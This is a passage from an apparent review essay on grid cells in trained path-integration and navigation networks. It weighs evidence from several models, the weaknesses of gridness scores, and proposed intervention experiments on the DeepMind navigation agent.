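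In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues restated their position that networks trained to path-integrate almost always succeed, but almost never develop grid-like maps unless researchers introduce the maps through mechanisms unrelated to path integration.

The two groups were partly arguing about different claims. Sorscher and colleagues proposed a theory of when hexagons form, and most of the sweep fits it. Schaeffer and colleagues disputed the broader idea that path integration alone produces grid cells. The reply does not support that idea, because the theory's conditions concern the target and the sign of the activity. The search of 1,086 runs is harder to reconcile with the reply, since those networks met the theory's condition and almost all of them failed. This may be because the theory describes a simplified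 fitting problem, while a recurrent network also has to learn to update its position estimate.

Dorrell and Whittington consider the need for careful tuning a lesser problem, because the brain could use the right settings. They are more concerned that the centre-surround targets match real place cells less well than Gaussian ones do. Tuning is a bigger concern for artificial agents. Evolution might have found the right settings for the brain, but an engineer training an agent to navigate has no reason to choose them unless the aim is to produce grid-like units.

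In ablations by Schøyen and colleagues, path integration depended more on band-like units than on the units with the highest gridness. Dorrell and Whittington cite a later explanation by Chu and colleagues, who found that such networks split two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems. Band-like units track each dimension, and the network then builds hexagonal maps from their stripes because the centre-surround target favours such maps. If this is right, the grid-like units in these networks are mostly a by-product of the output the modeller chose.

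### Other objectives that lead to hexagons

Several later models do without the disputed place cells. One approach is to require distances in the code to match distances in space. If g(x) is the list of unit activities at position x, a small step Δx should change the code by an amount proportional to its length:

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s·‖Δx‖,

with the same scale s in every direction and at every position. Mathematicians call this property conformal isometry. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) describes a model of this kind that developed hexagonal maps and could path-integrate almost perfectly for 30 steps. To stay accurate over 500 steps, it had to convert its code to a position and back every 20 steps.

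Distance matching can also produce hexagonal maps without path integration. Dorrell and Whittington describe work in which modellers obtained such maps by combining distance matching with non-negative activity and a penalty on total activity. They show that distance matching works much like a centre-surround target, since it favours waves of an intermediate length. The lattices again fell into two orientations, and adding path integration aligned them.

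Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Neural Representations*, started from what an action should do to the code. A step north has the same meaning everywhere, so they required one matrix T(Δx) for each movement that updates the code correctly from any position:

g(x + Δx) = T(Δx)·g(x).

An agent with such a code can make simple geometric inferences. For example, after going one step north, one east and one south, it can work out that a step west leads home, even if it has never taken that step.

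The requirement restricts the code to a limited number of waves, fewer than half the number of neurons. Dorrell and colleagues added non-negative, limited activity and an objective that keeps the codes for different places apart. These conditions lead to grid cells as follows:

1. A single non-negative unit does best by combining several waves into a lattice, for much the same reason as in the table above.
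2. The population can include only a few waves, so other units have to reuse them. They can do this if their maps are shifted copies of the first unit's map, which makes them a module.
3. The objective favours waves that are short enough to vary within the area the animal uses but longer than the finest distance it needs to resolve. A hexagonal arrangement fits the most waves into this range.
4. Two places that look alike in one module have to look different in another. The best solution therefore has several modules whose spacings are not related by simple ratios.

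This is one of only two models known to Dorrell and Whittington in which the best code has several aligned modules that were not built in. The objective avoids simple ratios such as 3:2, so the model's fourth step does not fit well with the factor of about 3/2 between modules that Stemmler and colleagues recommended. Dorrell and Whittington think it is unclear whether a constant ratio describes the modules of real animals well.

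The critics Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues built the other model in 2023. They trained a network by self-supervised learning, in which the training signal comes from relations among the network's own codes instead of from a supplied answer. As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, the training kept the codes for different places apart, matched small distances, limited the network's capacity and fixed the overall size of its activity. The movement determined the recurrent weights at each step. Several aligned modules developed without place cells as targets. So the critics objected to the claim that path integration alone was enough, but still thought trained networks might explain grid cells.

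A 2024 model by Tang, Barron and Bogacz instead changed the learning rule to predictive coding, in which units adjust their connections to reduce local prediction errors. The network developed one aligned module, but it was again trained to match centre-surround place cells. The result therefore supports the theory of Sorscher and colleagues but still depends on those centre-surround targets, the theory's most doubtful assumption.

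To separate the effects of path integration from those of the objective, Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best non-negative code with and without each requirement. They compared a linear objective, which continues to reward pushing apart places that are already easy to tell apart, with a nonlinear one, which concentrates on places that are still easily confused. When neurons were scarce, they obtained:

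| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Path integration changes the result in both rows. But when there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases. Lan and colleagues' agents had 100 LSTM units for a board of 64 squares, so even this theory, which favours the path-integration account, gives no reason to expect grid-like units in them. Many artificial networks have more units than they need, and a modeller usually has to restrict their activity or capacity to create the shortage that favours a grid code.

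### Path integration without grid-like units

Pettersen and colleagues trained a network that path-integrates without any grid-like units. It received velocities and a signal identifying which of six environments it was in, but no starting position, so it had to infer its position by moving around.

Their choice of output explains much of the result. They assigned each output unit a centre instead of a target. The centre is the average of the positions the agent visits, weighted by the unit's activity at each one. The network's estimate of its position is the average of these centres, weighted by the units' current activity. If a unit centred at (0.4, 0.5) has an activity of 3 and another centred at (0.8, 0.5) has an activity of 1, the estimate is (0.5, 0.5). Training reduced the squared error of this estimate, with a penalty on activity in the recurrent layer.

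The most active output units resembled place cells, and the most active recurrent units resembled border cells. About half of the output units were silent in the square arena. Based on their results, Pettersen and colleagues question whether path integration needs grid cells.

The method of reading out position probably discouraged grid-like output units. A unit with fields all over the arena has its centre near the middle wherever the agent is, so it contributes little to an accurate estimate of position. The recurrent units had no such restriction, but they didn't become grid-like. The network is a clear counterexample to the idea that path integration requires grid-like units, though it also shows how strongly the choice of output shapes the units.

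Hexagonal order did appear in the arrangement of the place-like units, whose centres clustered on a triangular lattice in open arenas. Each unit still had a single field, so none would pass a test for gridness. Pettersen and colleagues found preliminary evidence of similar clustering in recordings from mice.

### Predicting what comes next

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a network without any position targets. At each step it received a partly masked sensory observation, its speed and how far it had turned, and had to predict the next complete observation. The simulated observations were similar at nearby places, so they contained indirect information about position.

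The network had 2,048 recurrent units, half of which received the inputs directly. Wang and colleagues required it to obey Dale's law, the rule that a neuron's outgoing connections are either all excitatory or all inhibitory. They made 80 per cent of the units excitatory and fixed every unit's bias, a constant added to its input, at zero.

With a gridness threshold of 0.3, they counted 58 grid-like units, mostly among those without direct input, and 307 place-like units. They then changed one part of the design at a time:

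| Change | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| None | 58 |
| Connections free to have either sign | 3 |
| Bias learned instead of fixed at zero | 0 |
| Movement given in room-based directions | Still present |
| No movement input | Still present |

The constraint on connections appears to matter far more than the movement input, but the number of grid-like units varies widely between networks. Across ten networks with different random starting weights, Wang and colleagues found an average of 30.0 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19.2. The main network, with 58, was therefore well above average, and the count of 3 without the constraint is only about 1.4 standard deviations below the average. Repeated runs without the constraint would give a better estimate of its effect.

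The number of grid-like units also depends on the threshold. The 58 units make up less than 3 per cent of the network, but lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the number to 542. Wang and colleagues used this lower threshold when they tested 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and decay rate. Grid-like patterns were more common with high noise and disappeared when too much of the observation was masked, while place-like units formed under nearly all conditions. Because of the lower threshold, these tests are stronger evidence that periodic patterns are common in these networks than that well-formed lattices exist.

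The network developed grid-like units without movement input, but it may still have performed path integration. Wang and colleagues point out that it could infer its movement from how the observations change, and it might then have combined those movements into a record of position. The result does show that a modeller can obtain grid-like units without specifying path integration as the task or place cells as the target. Like most of the earlier networks, this one produced only a single module.

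### What grid-like units reveal about an agent's task

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are best understood as an accurate code for position that supports path integration and respects the limits of real neurons. They consider it well established that networks trained under all three conditions develop grid cells, but acknowledge that the exact constraints needed are still unclear. No single model yet reproduces all of the main findings, which are hexagonal maps, aligned modules, several spacings, and cells that respond to both grid position and direction. The journal's editors and referees thought the evidence for path integration was less definitive than the review sometimes implied.

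The review's conclusion is about why a brain with limited resources would use grid cells, and it does not imply that an artificial agent with grid-like units needs them for its task. Grid-like units would be strong evidence that the agent needs them only if they rarely appeared in networks that could do without them. If, to use invented figures, they appeared in 60 per cent of networks whose task requires them and 30 per cent of the others, finding them would raise the odds that a network needs them from even to only two to one. The real figures are unknown, but the models above show that targets, sign constraints and dropout can all affect whether grid-like units form, even when the task stays the same.

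Evidence that a task does not require grid-like units can be much stronger than evidence that it does, because one network that performs the task well without them is enough, provided the test could have detected them. Many networks now meet this standard for path integration in simulated arenas, including most of those in the 2022 sweep. Nobody has carried out a comparable sweep for shortcuts to a remembered goal.

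In the DeepMind agent, the inference is weaker still, because reward did not train the network that developed the grid-like units. To test whether a navigation task favours grid-like units, an experimenter could keep the network, the targets and the constraints fixed and change only the task. For example, the experimenter could train the same design to reach goals over increasingly long distances without landmarks, with many random starts at each distance. If grid-like units became more common as the distances grew, and networks with them navigated better than networks without them, that would be good evidence that the task favoured them.

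## What do the grid-like units encode?

The linear layer of the DeepMind agent encodes the agent's position, since the output units can predict place from it. It is less clear whether the grid-like units encode anything that the other units do not, and whether the layer provides a Euclidean measure of distance that the policy network uses. Gridness scores aren't enough to answer either question because they measure only the shape of a unit's activity map.

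### Smoothed noise can look grid-like

Sorscher and colleagues reported in 2023 that the units from the 2018 paper had gridness scores no higher than those of low-pass filtered noise, the smoothed random maps mentioned earlier. They also compared the 25 most grid-like of these units with the 25 most grid-like cells in each of two sets of animal recordings, and found the artificial units much less regular.

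A smooth random map can get a high grid score without containing a lattice. Smoothing gives the patches of activity a typical size and keeps their centres from lying very close together. A patch surrounded by others of similar size has about six neighbours, so the autocorrelogram can have roughly six peaks around its centre. Because a small arena holds few patches, chance arrangements don't average out. The score is based on Pearson correlations, which don't depend on a pattern's overall strength, so even a faint six-sided pattern can score well if little else varies within the ring.

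The arena's walls can also contribute to the triangular pattern. Sorscher and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that some of the waves that fit neatly into a square arena happen to lie about 60 degrees apart. For example, three waves that complete 4 and 1, 1 and 4, and 3 and −3 cycles along the two sides of a 2.2 m arena have directions 59 to 62 degrees apart (the minus sign means that the wave slopes the other way). A unit that combines these waves equally has a nearly triangular lattice with a spacing of about 61 cm, close to the average of 66 cm in the 2018 network.

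The directions don't have to match this closely. If three equally strong waves have the same wavelength but random directions, the chance that the second and third are both within 10 degrees of even 60-degree spacing from the first is 2 × (20/180)², or about 2.5 per cent. That would be about 13 units in a layer of 512.

The noise comparison weakens the case for calling the units "grid-like", but it does not show that training had no effect, since regular patterns appeared only with dropout. Comparing each unit with noise maps of the same smoothness would be a stricter test than shuffling.

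### Two sets of units with the same information

Even a perfect hexagonal map may not be a meaningful thing to interpret on its own. Suppose that a network has three units, each of which responds to one plane wave. Their activities are w₁, w₂ and w₃, all between −1 and 1, and their maps are stripes in directions 60 degrees apart. A second network mixes the same waves:

h = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/√3

p = (w₁ − w₂)/√2

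q = (w₁ + w₂ − 2w₃)/√6

If the crests of all three waves meet at one point, h has a hexagonal map. The map of p is a checkerboard of oblong patches, and that of q consists of wavy stripes. Here are the activities at three positions:

| Position | w₁, w₂, w₃ | h, p, q |
|---|---|---|
| Where the three crests meet | 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, 0, 0 |
| A second place | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.29, 0, 0.82 |
| A third place | 0, 1, 0 | 0.58, −0.71, 0.41 |

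Each set can be calculated from the other. For instance, w₁ = h/√3 + p/√2 + q/√6, which gives 0.5 at the second place. Because the mixtures are orthogonal and normalised, the distances between codes are the same in both networks. For example, the codes for the first two places are 1.66 apart.

A researcher who classified the units would still describe the networks differently, because the first has three band-like units and the second has a hexagonal one. The maps of p and q repeat at the same distances as the map of h, so a lenient gridness test might count p and q as grid-like too.

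Silencing any one unit in either network removes one of the code's three dimensions and a third of its variance. The effect on behaviour depends on what the next layer uses. If that layer uses only the difference between w₁ and w₂, silencing p severely impairs behaviour, while silencing h does no harm. The result of an ablation therefore reflects the connections to the next layer as well as the silenced unit.

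The same reasoning applies to the 2018 network because Banino and colleagues put no nonlinearity between the linear layer and the output units. If g is the layer's activity and W its outgoing weights, any invertible mixing matrix R can change g to Rg and W to WR⁻¹ without changing the output:

(WR⁻¹)(Rg) = Wg.

The position task alone thus does not favor hexagonal maps. Sorscher and colleagues argue that, in such models generally, many different mixtures are equally good without a further constraint.

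### How dropout and non-negativity change the choice

Dropout can favour one mixture over another because it silences units individually. With a squared-error loss, silencing half of the units at random and doubling the activity of the rest to compensate adds, on average, a penalty for each unit equal to its mean squared activity times the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

Suppose the waves differ in importance, so that both of these quantities are 3 for w₁, 2 for w₂ and 1 for w₃, and that their outgoing weights are orthogonal. The total penalty for the three striped units is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. In the mixed network, both quantities are 2 for h, 2.5 for p and 1.5 for q, so the total penalty is 4 + 6.25 + 2.25 = 12.5. Mixing lowers the penalty because no single unit carries all of the most important wave.

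Other mixtures can reduce the penalty to 12 without including a hexagonal map. Dropout also treats positive and negative activity alike, since reversing the signs of both a unit's activity and its outgoing weights changes nothing. According to the 2019 theory, a reliable preference for hexagons requires a constraint that treats the two signs differently. This suggests that dropout encouraged the 2018 units to combine waves but did not make the combinations regular, which would fit their uneven maps. The calculation is only a guide because the 2018 network used a cross-entropy loss.

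Non-negativity does treat the signs differently. A striped unit needs an added constant of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero, while h needs only 0.87. But p needs 1.41 and q needs 1.63, so the constraint does not favour this mixed set as a whole. Replacing p and q with shifted copies of h reduces the constants. The copies also require versions of the three waves shifted by a quarter of a period, for a total of six waves. This produces a population of hexagonal maps at different offsets, as in a grid module.

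### Structure that appears only in the population

Sorscher and colleagues found a similar difference between units and populations in their path-integration network, which had 4,096 non-negative recurrent units. They arranged the units on an imaginary sheet by the offsets of their maps. The outgoing connections of individual units showed no clear pattern on this sheet. Averaged over all units, the connections formed a centre-surround pattern, as in hand-designed models of grid cells.

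The network's response to movement was also distributed. In a hand-designed model, separate groups of units push the activity in different directions. The trained network had no such groups, but the combined effect of all its connections moved the activity along a torus in the correct direction, so a search for a "move east" unit would have missed the mechanism.

Unit labels still helped predict which units mattered in this network. Silencing the units with the highest gridness scores greatly increased position error, whereas silencing the lowest-scoring units had little effect. This conflicts with the pruning experiment by Schøyen and colleagues, in which high-gridness units mattered about as much as random ones. The choice of control may explain part of the difference, since low-scoring units could be less influential than average. It can't explain all of it, because Redman, Acosta and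 colleagues, in *Not so griddy* (2024), found that removing the most grid-like units from ordinary path-integration networks did more damage than removing random units, as did removing the most border-like or band-like units.

The DeepMind agent's linear units do not feed back into the LSTM, so they cannot drive path integration as these recurrent units do.

### Position, displacement, metric or basis functions?

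Banino and colleagues concluded that grid-like representations give agents a "Euclidean geometric framework". Their result could also fit weaker descriptions of the code:

| What the code might represent | What should be true |
|---|---|
| Position | Different places have different codes |
| Displacement | Activity depends on the difference between two places, wherever they are |
| Euclidean metric | The difference between two codes depends on the distance between the places, not on their location or direction |
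| Smooth basis functions | Weighted sums of the units' maps can approximate many other functions of position |

The activity of the grid-like units can fit more than one description, but position has the strongest support because the path-integration network learned to predict it accurately. The units cannot encode displacement to the goal, because that network never receives the goal's location. Only the policy network receives codes for both the current position and the goal, and Banino and colleagues decoded the distance and direction to the goal from that network.

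The wave example shows what a metric would involve. With all six waves, the distance D between the codes for two places separated by d is given by

D² = 2·Σᵢ(1 − cos(kᵢ·d)),

where each kᵢ gives the direction and frequency of one of the three original waves. For a lattice with a spacing of 60 cm, D is 0.73 at 5 cm and 1.41 at 10 cm, in almost every direction equally. Along a lattice axis it reaches 2.83 at 30 cm, then falls back to zero at 60 cm. One module therefore provides a metric only over short distances. Orthogonal mixing does not change D, so six striped units provide the same metric as six suitably mixed ones. A Euclidean metric is not evidence of hexagonal maps, or the reverse.

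*The Principle of Isomorphism* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused kinds of geometry: distance along the surface that the population's activity traces, straight-line distance between activity patterns, and the distance that a decoder recovers. D is of the second kind. The main evidence in the 2018 study is of the third kind and comes from the policy network. A sufficiently flexible decoder can recover Euclidean distances from a code whose own distances are distorted, as long as different places have different activity patterns.

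Xu and colleagues also show that two requirements each lead to a torus:

- **Path integration.** Movements can be added in any order, so the population's updates should have the same property. If activity is also limited and the code forms one continuous, closed surface, the mathematics of such additions leaves only a torus.
- **A flat metric.** On a closed surface, total curvature equals 2π times a number fixed by the surface's overall shape. A flat surface has zero curvature, and only the torus and the Klein bottle have zero for this number. The Klein bottle has no consistent left and right, which leaves the torus.

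Neither argument is enough to explain hexagonal maps. To test what else is needed, Xu and colleagues built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and trained it to match short distances in space. Hexagonal maps appeared only when the torus was of intermediate size. The maps were diffuse on a small torus and square-like on a large one. Xu and colleagues leave open what selects the hexagonal pattern.

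The requirement for a closed surface is reasonable for an animal that may wander indefinitely, but an agent in a walled arena could use a flat sheet with edges, such as plain coordinates. The 2018 network may have developed something similar. When Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall and let the simulated animal walk out of the training arena, the activity of the network's units usually stayed at the values it had reached at the boundary. A general Euclidean framework should keep working past the wall. Their own network did so when they penalised large recurrent weights during training, which suggests that this ability also depends on the modeller's choices. The DeepMind agent navigated in a larger maze, but its path-integration network also received visual predictions, so its success does not show that the movement-based code extended by itself.

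### Grids that bend near a rewarded place

Experiments on animals suggest that grid patterns become distorted near rewarded places, which would be a problem if the patterns serve as a fixed metric. In *Global Distortions from Local Rewards* (2024), Acosta, Dinc and colleagues reproduced a related effect in a network trained to path-integrate. After the initial training, more than 70 per cent of the network's units were grid-like. The researchers then trained it further with a loss that represented a reward by penalising position errors more heavily near the centre of the arena. The network did not choose actions or learn by reinforcement.

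The extra weight applied to a small area, but it distorted the units' maps across the whole arena, and some lattices became more diffuse. The network could still track its position. Acosta and colleagues present the topology of one grid module, where activity stayed on a torus if they froze the weights from the recurrent units to the simulated place cells, but not if those weights could change too.

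A network can encode position accurately even if the distances between its codes change, so successful navigation is weak evidence for an undistorted metric. The mixing example also helps explain the effect of freezing the weights. If the outgoing weights are fixed, the recurrent code has to stay compatible with them, but if both can change, the network can move to a different code that produces the same output.

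### Tracking two positions at once

Redman and colleagues studied a problem related to vector-based navigation. They trained five networks to track two moving agents in one arena and compared them with five that tracked only one agent. Each two-agent network received both agents' movements and learned to predict the summed place cell activity for their two positions.

The two-agent networks had weaker grid responses and stronger border and band responses than the one-agent networks. Many of their most grid-like maps resembled honeycombs instead of triangular lattices. Some units responded to the position of one agent relative to the other, which is a form of displacement. Redman and colleagues found no evidence that the networks' activity lay on a continuous toroidal attractor. Removing any one type of unit did less harm than in the one-agent networks.

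The maps plot activity against the position of only one agent, which could blur a lattice. To check this, Redman and colleagues made new maps with the other agent absent, and the result hardly changed. Having fewer units per agent did not explain the differences either, since one-agent networks half the size did not resemble the two-agent networks.

The two-agent networks could track a single agent to within 10 cm on average, but the one-agent networks had an error of about 1 m when given two agents. A strong grid code for one position was therefore not enough to track two agents, while networks that encoded a relation between the positions could do so with weaker grids. This is evidence against treating regular grids as a sign of vector calculations. The evidence is indirect because the networks had no goal to reach and did not need to compute the displacement between the agents.

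### Irregular maps as basis functions

The smooth basis functions in the table need not be regular. The more varied an agent's maps are, the more easily it can estimate future reward as a weighted sum of them. Sorscher and colleagues tested this by predicting place cell activity from increasing numbers of units. With only a few units, perfect hexagonal maps did as well as the maps from their trained network. Adding the network's irregular units kept improving the predictions, whereas adding more perfect hexagonal maps soon stopped helping. They found similar results when they replaced the place cells with random value functions.

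In one study, the irregular units from the 2018 network predicted the maps of 778 rat entorhinal neurons about as well as the units of the study's own network. Random smooth maps with the same average and correlations as the recordings predicted them essentially as well as neurons from another animal did.

For the DeepMind agent, these results make basis functions a plausible alternative to a Euclidean metric. The policy network could have learned headings and expected rewards from a varied set of smooth maps, including grid-like, patchy and border-like ones. If the linear layer encodes a Euclidean metric, its codes for any two places 10 cm apart should differ by the same amount everywhere in the arena and in every direction. Basis functions would not have to meet this condition.

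### Can the policy network use what a decoder finds?

Finding a perfect metric in the linear layer would not show that the agent uses it to navigate. In *Lessons from reinforcement learning for biological representations of space*, Muryy, Siddharth and colleagues (2019) examined an agent that saw only its current view and a target image, and learned from reward to reach the place the image showed. A separately trained decoder could recover the agent's coordinates from its internal activity, and the researchers could use that activity to estimate the midpoint between two learned locations. But the activity patterns were organised mainly by the current goal and camera direction, and less by location.

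A decoder and the agent's own output layer can use different parts of the same activity. If activity along one direction varies with the agent's east–west position, a decoder can read that position from it. But if the output layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, changing the activity along it has no immediate effect on what the agent does. Experimenters have to intervene on this activity to find out whether the policy network uses it.

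Replacing the goal grid code with one from another place was a step in this direction, and the agent went to the substituted location. A more precise test would shift the code by a known displacement and measure how far the agent's heading turns. The experimenter would first record the average grid code at many places, then freeze the agent's weights. In the following example, the goal is 1 m due north, and the substituted code remains in place for several steps:

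| Change to the code | Predicted heading | Predicted distance to goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | North | 1.00 m |
| Current code from 50 cm further east | 27° west of north | 1.12 m |
| Goal code from 50 cm further east | 27° east of north | 1.12 m |
| Both codes from 50 cm further east | North | 1.00 m |
| Current code from 50 cm further north | North | 0.50 m |

The second row follows because an agent whose position estimate is 50 cm too far east should aim 50 cm west for every metre north. In the final row, which separates distance from direction, the heading should stay the same but the policy network's estimate of future reward should rise.

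Over many trials, the experimenter would plot the actual change in heading against the predicted change. A slope near 1 would mean that the agent's heading fully follows the shifted code, and a slope near 0 would mean that it does not follow the code. The camera image would still show the true position, which could lower the slope, so the test should be run where the view reveals little about location. As a control, the experimenter would make changes of the same size in random directions of activity space, which might disturb the agent but should not turn it by the predicted angle.

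To rule out memorised headings, some of the shifts should move both codes to a combination of start and goal locations that was left out of training, such as a start in the south-west and a goal in the north-east.

The experimenter could then shift only the grid-like units, with patchy units as a control, as in the swap test proposed earlier. Shifting only some units produces combinations of activity that never occur naturally, so small shifts would be safer. However, a 10 cm shift would turn the heading by only about 6 degrees in this example, so the experiment would need many more trials. Since the division into units may be arbitrary, the experimenter should also shift the population's main spatial waves one at a time. If the heading followed the waves regardless of which units carried them, the policy network would be using a position code spread across the layer, and gridness would be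 a poor guide to which units matter.
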